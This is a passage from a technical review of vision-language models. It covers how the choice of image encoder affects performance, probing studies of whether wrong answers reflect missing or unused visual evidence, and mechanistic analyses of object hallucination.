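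An improvement from a second encoder does not prove that the first one lacked the information. Li, Koh and Du got a 6% gain from LLaVA-1.5-7B by changing only its decoding method, so that the image had more influence on the output. They describe this as on a par with the gain from interleaving CLIP and DINOv2 features. DINOv2 may therefore supply details that CLIP misses, or it may make details that CLIP already encodes easier to use.

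### Newer encoders

Replacing CLIP is simpler than adding to it. In Yang, Tang and colleagues' comparison, the leading encoders came from the SigLIP 2 and MetaCLIP families, which also learn by matching images with text. With Qwen2.5-1.5B and 224-pixel images, the original CLIP averaged 49.8 across 11 benchmarks, and a somewhat larger SigLIP 2 encoder averaged 53.0. But a newer encoder is not always better, since a MetaCLIP model the same size as CLIP averaged 48.8. The best choice also depended on the language model.

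None of the DINO, DINOv2 or DINOv3 encoders appeared in the top 50 of the 210 combinations. This may seem to contradict the results with CLIP-blind pairs, but the benchmarks reward different things. Pixio, which learned from images alone by reconstructing them, illustrates the point:

| Encoder, with Qwen2.5-1.5B | POPE | GQA | TextVQA | DocVQA | Average of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 89.2 | 51.3 | 32.6 | 14.2 | 49.8 |
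| Pixio | 90.1 | 54.0 | 11.2 | 8.3 | 46.0 |

Pixio did slightly better than CLIP on objects and relations but far worse on written text. Web captions often repeat the words that appear in an image, so CLIP's training rewards recognizing text, while an encoder trained on images alone learns letters only as shapes. All these encoders stayed frozen and the VLMs had relatively little training, which put encoders that need more adaptation at a disadvantage.

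Developers can also retrain CLIP itself. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* lists three methods, DIVA, GenHancer and un2CLIP, that use feedback from an image generator. Because the encoder has to provide enough information to generate the picture, this training favors keeping details that a caption leaves out. Each method's paper reports higher scores on MMVP's test for CLIP-type encoders.

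### Training the encoder with the language model

In another approach, used by Kimi K3, the language model's own training determines what the encoder keeps. Developers had not settled on one design in 2026. Brown and colleagues note that Muse Glimmer uses a frozen pre-trained encoder, while the Gemma team and Thinking Machines Lab have built models without an encoder.

These models differ in too many ways to compare directly, so Brown and colleagues trained their own, with language models of 0.6 to 6.4 billion parameters. They compared these new models at equal lifetime compute, which is the total compute used in every stage of training, including the encoder's. They tested an encoder trained from scratch and four kinds of pre-trained encoder. One kind learned by matching images with captions, as CLIP does, one learned from images alone, and two learned by writing captions.

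All four matched the encoder trained from scratch when pre-training used at most 15% of the compute. When it used 60%, they did clearly worse, because less compute was left for training the whole model. Even when Brown and colleagues didn't count the compute used for pre-training, more pre-training improved object recognition on ImageNet but not the answers to visual questions.

This weakens the case against contrastive training in particular. CLIP's loss does little to make the encoder keep orientation or count, but the encoder's starting point seems to matter little if it is trained further on questions and captions, together with the language model. However, the result is an average over 16 benchmarks, and equal averages could hide differences on individual visual patterns.

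Leaving out the encoder more clearly hurt visual performance, at every size and most of all on charts and written text. The missing parameters did not explain this gap, which remained when Brown and colleagues added 0.4 billion parameters, the size of the encoder, to the language model, although its text scores improved. The gap grew when they started from a language model already trained on text.

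Shukor and colleagues found in 2025 that small encoder-free models did as well as models with an encoder, or slightly better. Brown and colleagues attribute this to the study's design. The encoder may have learned too slowly, and averaging the loss on captions with the loss on text hid the difference in vision.

In their own experiments, performance depended on having parameters that process only visual tokens, whether or not these formed a separate encoder. Models with such parameters in the first layers of the language model did about as well as models with an encoder, and could start answering sooner because no other network had to run first. If the question came before the image, it could also influence which details these parameters kept, whereas an encoder that receives only the image can't take the question into account.

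## Is the visual evidence behind a wrong answer missing or unused?

Even with a good encoder, a VLM may call a red traffic light green because its language model doesn't use the information it receives. To find out how often this happens, researchers compare a VLM's answers with what they can read directly from its encoder. If the readout is right where the VLM is wrong, the encoder probably passed on the necessary information.

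### Reading the encoder directly

*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison of this kind. Its benchmark, BlindTest, has seven tasks with simple shapes, such as telling whether two circles overlap or counting how many times two lines cross. People find these tasks trivial, but four leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 58% accuracy.

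The researchers then trained linear probes on the averaged patch vectors of two small open-weight models. The probes were at least 99.4% accurate on both the circles and the lines, before and after the connector. The VLMs themselves were 33% and 38% accurate on the lines, where chance is 33%, and 73% and 84% accurate on the circles, where chance is 50%.

This comparison favours the probes, which had trained on thousands of images of exactly these shapes. A probe trained on circles that almost touched or barely overlapped also worked on circles with larger gaps or overlaps, but a probe trained on those easier cases did poorly on the close ones. If the encoder had a simple, explicit signal for "overlapping", both probes would probably have found it.

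*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses readouts that need no training. In three of its six tasks, the model is given a marked point in one image and has to pick the matching point from four options in another. Depending on the task, the match is the same spot in the same scene (low-level matching), the same part of a different animal or car (semantic correspondence), or a part with the same function, such as a handle (object affordance). The readout compares the encoder's vector at the marked point with its vector at each option and chooses the most similar one.

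Their other tasks ask which of two objects is closer to the camera, which of two paintings matches the style of a third, and which image in a set shows a different object from the rest. In the last task, the other images all show the same object from different angles. Only the depth task needed a trained readout. The VLMs combined various frozen encoders with Vicuna, the language model in LLaVA-1.5.

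| Task | Guessing | CLIP, read directly | VLM with CLIP | Same VLM, blank image | DINOv2, read directly | VLM with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level matching | 25% | 53.2% | 18.1% | 24.5% | 81.9% | 17.0% |
| Semantic correspondence | 25% | 38.4% | 29.7% | 29.8% | 53.6% | 22.5% |
| Object affordance | 25% | 29.5% | 17.1% | 14.9% | 41.1% | 15.5% |
| Depth | 50% | 85.2% | 62.3% | 61.8% | 88.7% | 65.3% |
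| Art style | 50% | 76.1% | 53.8% | 43.9% | 67.5% | 53.0% |
| Different 3D object | 32.5% | 50.3% | 32.8% | 30.7% | 59.8% | 31.5% |

On most of the tasks, the VLM with CLIP did about as well with a blank image as with the real one. DINOv2 was the best of four encoders on five tasks when read directly, but the VLM built on it was not the best on any. DINO encoders may therefore have done poorly in Yang, Tang and colleagues' comparison partly because DINO vectors are hard for a language model to use.

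But the direct readouts had an advantage. The researchers supplied the positions of the points and the right way to compare them, whereas the VLM had to find the labels and work out what to compare. The two images also had to be combined into one small input for the VLM, because these VLMs were not built for several images. Qwen-VL, which accepts separate images, did better on the 3D task, at 43%. Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL generally showed the same kind of drop from readout to answer, even though their developers had trained the encoders further as part of the VLM.

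### Which part of the model is responsible?

One of the three explanations Fu and colleagues considered is that the connector or the language model destroys the visual information. To test this, they applied the same readouts to the visual tokens after the connector and after each layer of the language model. Accuracy mostly held up. The clearest drops came after the last layer, where they cannot affect the answer because no later layer reads those tokens.

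Unclear prompts could also explain the gap. To test this, the researchers placed up to ten extra vectors before the prompt and trained them on 1,000 examples of the task, leaving the model unchanged. One vector helped slightly and adding more made little difference, so better wording would probably not close the gap.

The remaining possible explanation was how the language model uses the visual tokens. The researchers fine-tuned the encoder, the connector and the language model separately on 5,000 examples of each task, with the same number of trainable parameters each time. Fine-tuning the language model produced the largest gains on most tasks, although the gain on the 3D task was small. On the matching tasks, it also made the model's early layers attend more to the marked points.

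Fine-tuning the language model also weakened its preference for certain answer letters. The researchers measured this preference with the total variation distance:

distance = ½ × sum over letters of |share of the model's answers − share of the right answers|

If four letters are right equally often, a model that always answers "A" has a distance of 0.75. On low-level matching, the distance was 0.49 for the original model, 0.50 after fine-tuning the encoder, 0.36 after fine-tuning the connector, and 0.12 after fine-tuning the language model. A low distance does not mean the answers are right, since random answers would also be evenly spread.

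These results show that the language model is the best place for a repair, but not that the fault lies there. The language model has to turn the visual tokens into an answer letter, so it may be the easiest part to teach a new task. The degradation tests are better evidence about where the fault lies, because they show that a simple comparison of the visual tokens inside the language model would still have given many right answers.

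### Estimating the share of utilization failures

A gap in accuracy doesn't directly show what share of errors are utilization failures. Veikherman and colleagues estimated this share for LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They used 6,074 photographs with more than 17 objects on average, and asked the models about the colour, material or shape of one object. Each question listed the possible answers: 11 colours, 15 materials or 5 shapes. LLaVA got about 39% of the questions wrong.

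Their probe, VELens, looks for the right answer in the visual tokens over the object, using a region that annotators had marked:

1. Apply the logit lens to each of these visual tokens at every layer, which ranks all the words in the vocabulary.
2. Calculate the share of competing words, such as the names of other colours, that rank below the right one.
3. Average this share over the object's tokens to get one score per layer.
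4. Combine the scores with a logistic regression, which decides whether evidence for the answer is present.

Suppose the right colour is red. The ten other colours give 40 competing entries, because the method includes each name in four forms, with or without a capital letter and with or without a preceding space. If "red" ranks above 36 of them at some visual token, the score there is 36/40, or 0.9. The probe compares "red" only with other colours, so it can detect a colour that an ordinary logit-lens reading would miss because it looks for the top word in the whole vocabulary.

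A second part of the probe checks for evidence of the object, and VELens counts the evidence as present only if both parts find it. The object part can use the same word rankings, but it worked better using attention from the object's name in the question to the object's region. The full probe distinguished attributes that annotators had marked as present from those they had marked as absent with an AUC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen.

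VELens found the evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. If the probe were perfect, these would be the shares of errors in which the evidence was present but unused.

### A lower bound for an imperfect probe

The probe can make mistakes in both directions, so Veikherman and colleagues derived bounds on the true share. Let μ be the share of errors for which the evidence is really present. The rate at which the probe finds no evidence is then

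P(not found) = μ × P(not found if present) + (1 − μ) × P(not found if missing)

The first term cannot be negative, so

P(not found) ≥ (1 − μ) × P(not found if missing)

Nobody can measure the last probability directly, because nobody knows in which cases the evidence is missing. The researchers replace it with a rate they can measure, by adding noise to the object and running the probe again. They assume that the probe comes up empty at least as often when the evidence is really missing as it does on these noisy images. The inequality then gives

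μ ≥ 1 − P(not found) / P(not found with noise)

For LLaVA, the probe found no evidence in 15.6% of the errors. The published bound implies that this rose to about 69.3% with noise:

μ ≥ 1 − 0.156 / 0.693 = 0.775

If the assumption holds, then at least 77.5% of LLaVA's errors and 61.0% of Qwen's are therefore utilization failures. Blurring everything in the image except the object gives an upper bound in a similar way, but the blurring changed the probe's results so little that this bound is almost uninformative.

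More noise raises the bound. If the noise made the probe fail every time, the formula would return the original estimate of 84.4%. The researchers made the more cautious choice of a moderate noise level, 30%, at which people can still recognise the object and its attributes.

The assumption itself is harder to defend. It means that the probe wrongly finds evidence in at most 31% of the LLaVA errors where that evidence is missing. But the visual tokens might represent a table clearly without representing what it is made of, and "wood" could still rank highly because most tables are wooden. Noise makes the table harder to recognise, so it also removes the basis for this guess. The noisy images may therefore make the probe look more reliable than it is. If the probe wrongly found evidence in 60% of the cases where it was missing, the lower bound would be 1 − 0.156 / 0.40, or 61%.

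The AUC doesn't settle this, because it measures whether the probe can tell right attributes from wrong ones, mostly on objects whose attributes the model may well have encoded. It would help to test the probe on objects that are clearly recognisable but missing only the attribute in question, such as cars in a black-and-white photograph.

Some of the errors may also be differences in wording. To keep the answer lists short, the researchers counted beige as white and octagonal as triangular. If a model calls an octagonal sign "round", the answer counts as wrong, while a probe trained on the same labels can learn to output "triangular". This would look like a utilization failure even though the model had used the visual evidence.

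The estimates apply only to the colour, material and shape of a single object. Veikherman and colleagues point out that a question such as whether a cat is to the left of a dog needs a different probe, since evidence that both animals are present doesn't show how they are arranged. A few patches can also be enough to show colour or material, so errors about them may be especially likely to be utilization failures. The share of these failures could be quite different for counting, small text or absent objects.

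### Directing attention to the object

If the evidence is present but unused, making the model attend to it should help. Veikherman and colleagues added 2 to the attention scores between the query tokens and the visual tokens over the object, in every layer and head. This multiplies the corresponding attention weights by e², or about 7.4, before softmax normalizes them. They chose 2 because it made fewer than 5% of right answers wrong.

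The change corrected 25.2% of the errors for which VELens had found evidence, compared with 12% of the others. This difference supports the diagnosis, because extra attention should help more when there is relevant evidence to attend to. In one example, the answer about an object's material changed from "wood" to "glass".

This result is not conclusive, since objects for which the probe finds evidence may also be larger or clearer, and therefore easier to get right with any kind of help. As for the 12%, either the probe missed evidence in some of those cases, or a disturbance of this size sometimes corrects a wrong answer by luck. In three quarters of the cases where VELens found evidence, extra attention to the object was not enough. The model may have trouble with a later step, or the information may be in a form that it cannot use.

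### Two ways to lose a match between images

Zhaoning Zhang's matching experiments show that "unused" can describe quite different faults. The model must match a marked item in one image with one of four options in another. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B on three versions of this task. The answer-position probe reads only the hidden state from which the model produces its answer. The region readout compares visual tokens at positions the researcher supplied.

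| | Exact copies of squiggles | Same point in the same scene | Same part of a different object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answers | 41% | 77.0% | 43.8% |
| Answer-position probe | 64% | 80.4% | 43.3% |
| Advantage of region readout over that probe | 36.0 points | 5.8 points | 16.3 points |
| Attention to the marked item, right option relative to wrong ones | 10.4 times | 1.9 times | 1.3 times |

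The last row shows attention in the 32 heads that compare the two images. For exact copies, the right option attends to the marked squiggle about ten times as much as the wrong options do. The result of the comparison reaches the answer position, where the probe can read it, but the model often gives a different answer.

For parts of different objects, such as the left ears of two cats, the visual tokens hold information about the match, but the heads barely distinguish the right option from the wrong ones. The probe at the answer position does no better than the model's own answers, so little of the extra information in the visual tokens seems to reach that position. InternVL3.5-8B and Gemma-3-12B showed the same pattern, and the region readout had advantages of 25.9 and 14.3 points on this version of the task.

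The lack of names for squiggles doesn't seem to explain why exact copies are hard, because the gap between the probe and the model's answers was almost the same for ten familiar shapes. With these, Qwen3-VL-8B could name the marked shape and could find the letter next to a shape it was asked for. Doing one step after the other would have given the right answer about 82% of the time, but the model was right only 63% of the time. Like recalling a fact about a pictured person, the task requires two steps that the model can do separately but does not reliably combine.

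### Does the model use what the probe reads?

When Zhang removed or amplified the signal that the probe reads, accuracy on exact copies barely changed. Pushing the hidden state towards one of the probe's other answers changed at most 1.6% of the model's answers, no more than random pushes did.

For comparison, Zhang pushed the same hidden state in the direction that the output layer associates with a different letter. This switched the answer in 10% to 19% of cases when the images showed the same scene, but in only 3% to 4% with squiggles. The layer can affect the answer, but on the squiggle task it has little influence in any direction tested. The experiment is good evidence that strengthening the probe's signal at this layer would not fix the errors. It is weaker evidence that the model never uses the result of its comparison, because that result could also reach the output through other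 layers.

This is a problem for any estimate that counts decodable information as available to the model. VELens does not test whether the model's answers depend on the word rankings it reads, so some of the evidence it finds could be like the squiggle signal, which a researcher can easily read but which has no effect on the model's answers.

### Training the comparison

For parts of different objects, the weak step seems to be the comparison itself. Zhang trained only the query and key matrices of the comparison heads, about 0.02% of the model's parameters, on 2,000 pairs of photographs. Accuracy rose by 28 points in Qwen3-VL-8B and 25 points in InternVL3.5-8B. To find out whether these heads were special, Zhang also trained other parts of the models:

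| Part of the model that training changed | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| Comparison heads | 71.2% | 60.5% |
| Random heads in the same layers | 67.7% | 58.4% |
| Other heads with similar attention between images | 67.9% | 58.0% |
| All layers, with slightly more trained parameters | 79.2% | 72.8% |

The first two rows show a large gain, but very little of it depends on choosing the comparison heads. Training random heads in the same layers came within 4 points, and spreading the training over all layers did clearly better.

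The models trained in all layers provide better evidence for the comparison heads' role. Zhang took these heads' attention from the trained models and inserted it into the untrained ones. This recovered 35% to 51% of the gain in Qwen3-VL-8B and 21% to 30% in InternVL3.5-8B, while attention from random heads recovered at most 7%. Giving the trained models the untrained models' attention removed at most 17% of the gain in Qwen3-VL-8B and 5% in InternVL3.5-8B. Better comparison in these heads can therefore produce part of the gain, but the trained models also have other ways to find the match.

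Without training, all four options attended to the marked point in the first image, whether they matched it or not, apparently because it was the only conspicuous one. When Zhang drew similar marks on the points that matched the wrong options, those options attended to their own matching points instead. Training mostly stopped the wrong options from attending to the marked point. Simply sharpening the heads' attention did not help, which fits the idea that they compare the wrong features rather than the right ones too weakly.

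The improvement carried over to points in the same scene, where accuracy rose from 78.2% to 93.4% in Qwen3-VL-8B and from 53.1% to 83.7% in InternVL3.5-8B. But the training also lowered InternVL3.5-8B's accuracy on exact copies of squiggles from 52.6% to 36.6%.

### Counting and 3D objects

For counting, too, probes on the encoder's output are often more accurate than the VLM's answers. In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained probes on averaged vectors from the encoder and the connector, using generated images with one to four objects. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the probes were 93.0% accurate at the encoder and 94.0% after the connector, compared with 81.0% for the model's answers. The 13-billion-parameter version had nearly the same probe results, but only 73.8% of its answers were correct.

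According to Zhang's account, Pang and colleagues found in 2026 that counting fails even when a linear classifier can still separate the numbers, and they trace the bottleneck to the late step that turns this information into a number word. *Blinded by Language* reports the opposite for counting overall, finding that multimodal models do better than their own vision backbones at counting and at relations between objects, but 10% to 15% worse at recognising objects. Whether a VLM improves on its encoder or fails to use its output evidently depends on how researchers extract information from the encoder.

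The gap is much larger for exact counts of 3D objects. Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model from 2026, has to count the blocks of each colour in an object made of 10 to 15 blocks, given two opposite views of it. It gets every count right for 3% of the objects, compared with 93% for people. A probe on the visual tokens at the input to the language model gets every count right for 65%. The model itself reaches 52% when the same blocks are laid out as separate flat tiles, so much of the difficulty seems to come from the 3D views rather than from counting colours.

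In other cases, reading the encoder directly doesn't work well either. On Fu and colleagues' 3D task, even the best encoder picked out the different object only 60% of the time, and they note that people consistently outperform vision models at judging 3D shape. SigLIP's readout for object affordance was right 24.8% of the time, no better than guessing. A better language model may not be enough for such tasks, or for some of the image pairs that CLIP represents almost identically.

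But when a probe fails to find information, that doesn't prove the information is missing. Chandhok and colleagues found that probes did poorly at telling whether one object was above, below, left or right of another, and blamed the encoder. Yet the VLMs answered correctly more often than the probes did, so the encoders must have passed on more information than the probes could read. The probes probably missed it because the researchers averaged the patch vectors, whereas LLaVA-1.5 reads positions from the individual vectors, as Li, Koh and Du showed.

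### Does the probe do the work itself?

A photograph of a red traffic light contains the colour in its pixels, and a large enough network could read it, so in that sense the evidence is almost never missing. Saying that a model has encoded something is only informative if the probe that reads it is simple. A complex probe may be computing an answer that the model never represented in a usable form.

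For example, Chandhok and colleagues' probe identified dog breeds correctly from the output of LLaVA-1.5-7B's encoder 91.9% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 19.9% of the time. The encoder distinguished the breeds, and the probe had learned from labelled photographs which name goes with which appearance. The model had probably never learned to match the visual vectors to the names, because only 0.17% of the examples in LLaVA's fine-tuning data were about dog breeds.

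The researchers' control with shuffled labels does not rule this out, because the link between appearance and breed is real.

VELens is less open to this objection than most probes. It learns only one weight per layer for the word rankings, while an ordinary linear probe learns one for every number in the hidden state. It also uses the model's own output layer to connect visual tokens with words. A version trained on some colours or materials still worked on others it hadn't seen in training, which it could hardly have learned to compute from scratch.

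The readout has the object's location, which the model lacks. In a photograph with 17 objects, finding the right one is part of the task. Zhang's squiggle task shows how much a known position can help a readout. Veikherman and colleagues reasonably count a failure to find the object as a utilization failure, so their 84.4% includes errors in which the model may have read the colour of the wrong object.

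We can also test this without a probe by training the language model while leaving the encoder unchanged. If the VLM then answers correctly, the encoder's output must have contained enough information. When Zhang trained all layers of Qwen3-VL-8B's language model, accuracy on parts of different objects rose from 43% to 79%, so missing information in the encoder's output cannot explain most of the original errors. With the coloured blocks, training Qwen3.5-27B's language model on 800 examples raised its accuracy from 3% to 69%, slightly above the probe, which had learned from the same 800 objects. Before this training, the model had done far worse than the probe largely because only the probe had been trained on the task.

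Even then, the model did not consistently use what it had learned. When asked which colours were most common in an object, the trained model was right 35% of the time from the images, but 74% of the time when given its own counts as text.

Further training can show that the encoder's output contains enough information for a task, but not whether the original model could already use it. For dog breeds and block counts, the information is probably present but the model has not learned to use it. More training examples of the right kind should help with these, but extra attention to the object may not. The case that a model fails to use evidence it could use is stronger for everyday colours and materials, because the model has already learned the words for them and those words rank highly in the visual tokens over the object.

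## What happens inside a model that reports an absent object?

When a model gets the colour of a car wrong, researchers can search the visual tokens over the car for the right colour, but an absent object has no tokens of its own. If a model mentions a bench in a photograph that has none, the only evidence against the bench is that no part of the image looks like one, so researchers have to explain where the word "bench" came from.

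There are three main candidates. Some visual tokens may contain a false signal, for example because a railing resembles a bench. The visual tokens may be right, but the last token may take up too little from them. Or the last token may take up the right information and the language prior may outweigh it, because parks usually have benches. In Veikherman and colleagues' terms, a false signal is a representation failure, and the other two are utilization failures. Each cause predicts something different about the hidden states:

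| Cause | Visual tokens | Last token | Change that should remove the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| False visual signal | Some resemble a bench | Receives support for "bench" from the image | Replacing those visual tokens |
| Weak reading | None resemble a bench | Receives little from the image | Strengthening what the image contributes |
| Language prior | None resemble a bench | Receives the right information, but also stronger support for "bench" from elsewhere | Removing the components that supply this support |

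These predictions are hard to test separately because the causes' effects add together. Suppose the image adds 2 to the logit of "no" and the language prior adds 3 to the logit of "yes", so the model answers "yes". Either doubling the image's contribution or halving the prior's would correct the answer. A successful correction therefore doesn't show whether the image's contribution was too weak or the prior too strong.

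### False signals in the visual tokens

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models*, used a linear probe to look for false signals. The probe takes one token's hidden states from all layers of LLaVA and gives a probability for each kind of object. LLaVA described two benches in a photograph of a skateboarder, but the photograph contained no benches. The probe gave "bench" a high probability at some of the visual tokens, and again where the model wrote "benches". The words of the description cannot have caused the signal at the visual tokens, because the causal mask stops those tokens from attending to text that comes after them.

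However, the probe was trained to predict which objects LLaVA mentioned in its own descriptions, not which objects were in the photographs. If LLaVA often mentions benches in skate parks, features of a skate park would be enough for a high score, even if no visual token resembled a bench. The illustration also covers only one photograph.

In *EAZY*, Che, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence because they changed the visual tokens. In their main example, a model described apples and oranges at a fruit stand that had neither. They found the visual tokens that received the most attention when the model produced these words, and set them to zero. The model's description then no longer included apples and oranges, but did include kiwis, which were in the image. Zeroing only three tokens over a papaya had the same effect, and the logit lens decoded those three as "apple" and "orange".

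They then collected 200 MSCOCO photographs that reliably caused hallucinations. Zeroing the five most attended visual tokens for each hallucinated object removed 74% of them from the descriptions. Zeroing eight tokens removed about 80% of the hallucinated objects, compared with about 10% of the real ones.

Many hallucinated objects evidently depend on a few image patches, which would not be expected if they came from a prior that ignores the image. But the patches need not look like the object. In another of their examples, the model's report of a non-existent baseball glove depended on the tokens over a baseball. Removing the ball would stop the model from reporting the glove whether it had mistaken the ball for a glove or the ball had only made a glove seem likely. Images do contain cues that mislead models by making an answer seem likely. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models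 Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that masking the parts of an image that call up the expected answer improved accuracy more than random masking did, on all five tasks and in both models tested.

Size also explains part of the contrast with real objects. The fairly small objects in Neo and colleagues' replacement experiment covered about 13 visual tokens on average, so zeroing eight tokens often leaves part of a real object intact. The few real objects that disappeared in Che, Liu and colleagues' test tended to be small or near the edge.

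Experiments on the encoder also suggest that some errors have a visual cause. In *Beyond Language Priors* (2026), every tested way of degrading LLaVA-1.5-7B's visual features lowered its POPE accuracy, and a stronger encoder raised it. Poor features can therefore cause object errors, but the experiments don't measure what share of ordinary errors they cause.

*A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested CLIP alone by having it match images with sentences such as "There is a dog in the image". CLIP was 83.3% accurate on POPE's random objects, which the paper interprets as a sign of hallucination in the encoder. But LLaVA reached 91.3% with CLIP as its encoder, so some of CLIP's errors must come from how it matches images with text, as in Li, Koh and Du's experiments.

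### Attention to the image

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*, found signs that a model reads the image weakly when it reports an absent object. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 2,000 MSCOCO photographs, and the descriptions contained 4,397 mentions of real objects and 1,842 of hallucinated ones. For each mention, they summed the last token's attention to all the visual tokens just before the model produced the word. This sum, the visual attention ratio, was consistently high for real objects in layers 5 to 26.

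They divide these layers into two stages. In layers 5 to 18, which they call visual information enrichment, the last token attends to the image, but the logit lens shows that this attention adds little to the probability of the right word. Decoding the visual tokens with the same method produces words unrelated to their patches. In layers 19 to 26, which they call semantic refinement, attention adds more to the probability of the right word, and the visual tokens decode to words that fit their patches. On this account, the model first gathers visual information and then interprets it.

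The difference in attention over these layers is real. But Krojer and colleagues' LatentLens could decode most visual tokens from the start, so layer 19 may only be where the tokens reach a form that the output layer can decode.

To compare real and hallucinated objects, Jiang and colleagues used a single score:

score = sum over layers 5 to 18 of (visual attention ratio, averaged over heads)

Hallucinated objects had lower scores than real ones, and the score distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.74. Attention was also less consistent across heads for hallucinated objects. When the model mentioned a bus that was in the image, the heads attended to the bus, but when it mentioned people who weren't there, different heads attended to different objects. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the last token then receives a weak mixture of information about several objects, which later layers turn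 into the wrong word.

*Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) disagrees, reporting that real and hallucinated objects often receive the same amount of attention. Both findings can be true, since an AUC of 0.74 leaves a large overlap between the two groups. The papers disagree more about what attention means. *Same Attention, Different Truths* distinguishes hallucinations caused by visual uncertainty from those caused by context, such as reporting a microwave in a kitchen that has none. It argues that in the context cases, the model attends to some region only because it has learned to do so before naming any object. If so, strong attention is weak evidence that the object is in the image.

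Weak attention is ambiguous as well, because it may be a result of the language prior. If the preceding words already make "fork" likely, the image has less to add. Position in the caption may also explain part of the difference. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning*, measured how much each word depends on the image:

visual dependence = log P(word, with image) − log P(word, with visual features set to zero)

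In LLaVA-1.5's captions, average dependence on the image fell from 0.39 in the first half to 0.07 in the second, which means the image made a typical word about 48% more likely at first and 7% more likely later. If hallucinated objects tend to come late in a caption, they will seem less connected to the image for that reason alone. Late words can get visual information from earlier ones, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean that the model neglects the image. Low dependence was a poor sign of hallucination by itself, with an AUC of 0.59.

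### What the rest of the caption contributes

Other measurements of captions point more clearly to the language prior. *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* (2026) reports that hallucinations cluster in and around words that barely depend on the image, and that the hallucinated object is often the second of a pair that commonly appears together. In *Revisit What You See* (2025), the model gave real objects a higher probability on average than hallucinated ones when it had the image. When the researchers removed the visual tokens but kept the caption, the hallucinated objects became more probable than the real ones, so the image had been counteracting the text's bias towards them.

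The same work examined 190 points at which a model produced a hallucinated object. In 95.8% of them, at least one object that was in the image ranked among the 500 most likely words. This is weak evidence that the model had the right alternative available, because a photograph can contain many objects and any of them counts, even if it would make no sense at that point in the sentence.

*Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* (2026) describes how attention heads may have different roles. When the researchers masked an object in the image, one layer-31 head's attention to the image fell from 0.264 to 0.206. A layer-15 head that follows the text continued to support the object's name, using the recent context and the part of the word already written. The drop is modest, and masking is an artificial form of absence, but the result illustrates how a model can continue a fluent sentence after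 losing the visual evidence for it.

The sources of support for a hallucinated object are hard to separate in practice. *VisER* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such an object can have strong support inside the model because it fits the scene, something related is nearby, or it follows naturally from the text. A knife on a table can make "fork" more likely through the image, and again through the text once the caption has mentioned the knife.

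### Two pathways for wrong "yes" answers

With yes/no questions, there is no growing caption to influence the answer. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* uses 1,000 such questions from POPE's adversarial set. In each of five VLMs, the researchers added strong noise to all visual tokens, then restored the normal output of one component at a time, either the attention or the feed-forward network of one layer. A component's effect is how far restoring it moves the logit difference between the right and the wrong answer.

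They then compared each component's effect when the model correctly answered "no" and when it wrongly answered "yes". Components with a clearly larger effect in the correct cases form the grounding pathway, and those with a clearly larger effect in the wrong cases form the hallucination pathway.

| Model | Wrong "yes" answers | Grounding components | Hallucination components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 13.1% | 14 | 12 |
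| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 13.4% | 18 | 30 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 15.9% | 11 | 20 |
| InternVL3-8B | 12.6% | 21 | 6 |
| InternVL3-14B | 13.4% | 29 | 16 |

In all five models, the grounding components were mostly in the middle and late layers, and the hallucination components mostly in the early layers and near the two ends of the network. Within each pathway, the components largely duplicated one another. On average, restoring a whole pathway had only about a third of the summed effects of restoring each component separately.

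Restoring a grounding component usually favoured the right answer when the model was right and the wrong answer when it was wrong. *Dual-Pathway Circuits* interprets this reversal as the language prior taking over the grounding components.

The reversal fits a misleading visual signal, or a scene that makes the object seem likely, better than it fits a prior that doesn't depend on the image. The noise affects only the image, and the question stays the same, so whatever a restored component adds must depend on the image. A habit of answering "yes" would be present with and without the noise. Some reversal is to be expected in any case, because restoring part of a run tends to move the answer towards that run's own answer, and the researchers had selected runs with wrong answers.

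In a more informative experiment, the researchers suppressed the hallucination components by multiplying their output by a factor below one. They chose the factor using 100 questions and tested it on 400 others. Wrong "yes" answers fell by 40% in LLaVA-1.6 and by up to 76% in Llama-3.2-Vision, while accuracy fell by at most 2 points. Scaling down the same number of randomly chosen components did not help and tended to increase hallucination. When the researchers switched off the grounding components instead, accuracy dropped to chance.

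Since accuracy changed little, the suppression may have made the models more inclined to say "no" without making them much better at telling present objects from absent ones. Both wrong "yes" and wrong "no" answers lower accuracy, so if wrong "yes" answers become rarer and accuracy does not rise, wrong "no" answers must have become more common by at least as much. Some of the reductions are also small. LLaVA-1.6's rate fell from 5.0% to 3.0%, a difference of at most eight questions, and only when the researchers limited the suppression to its ten strongest components. Suppressing all 30 lowered accuracy by 9 points.

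Results on AMBER's questions about attributes and relations suggest that the pathway is more than a general tendency to say "yes". Without further tuning, the suppression reduced relation hallucinations by 36% to 47% in three of the five models, but reduced attribute hallucinations in only two, by 17% and 23%. A general shift towards "no" should have helped with attributes too. *Dual-Pathway Circuits* suggests that attribute errors may instead come from imprecise visual features. That conflicts with Veikherman and colleagues' estimate that most errors about colour, material and shape occur despite adequate evidence. The limited transfer to attributes doesn't show which explanation is right, because a prior about colours could act through other components.

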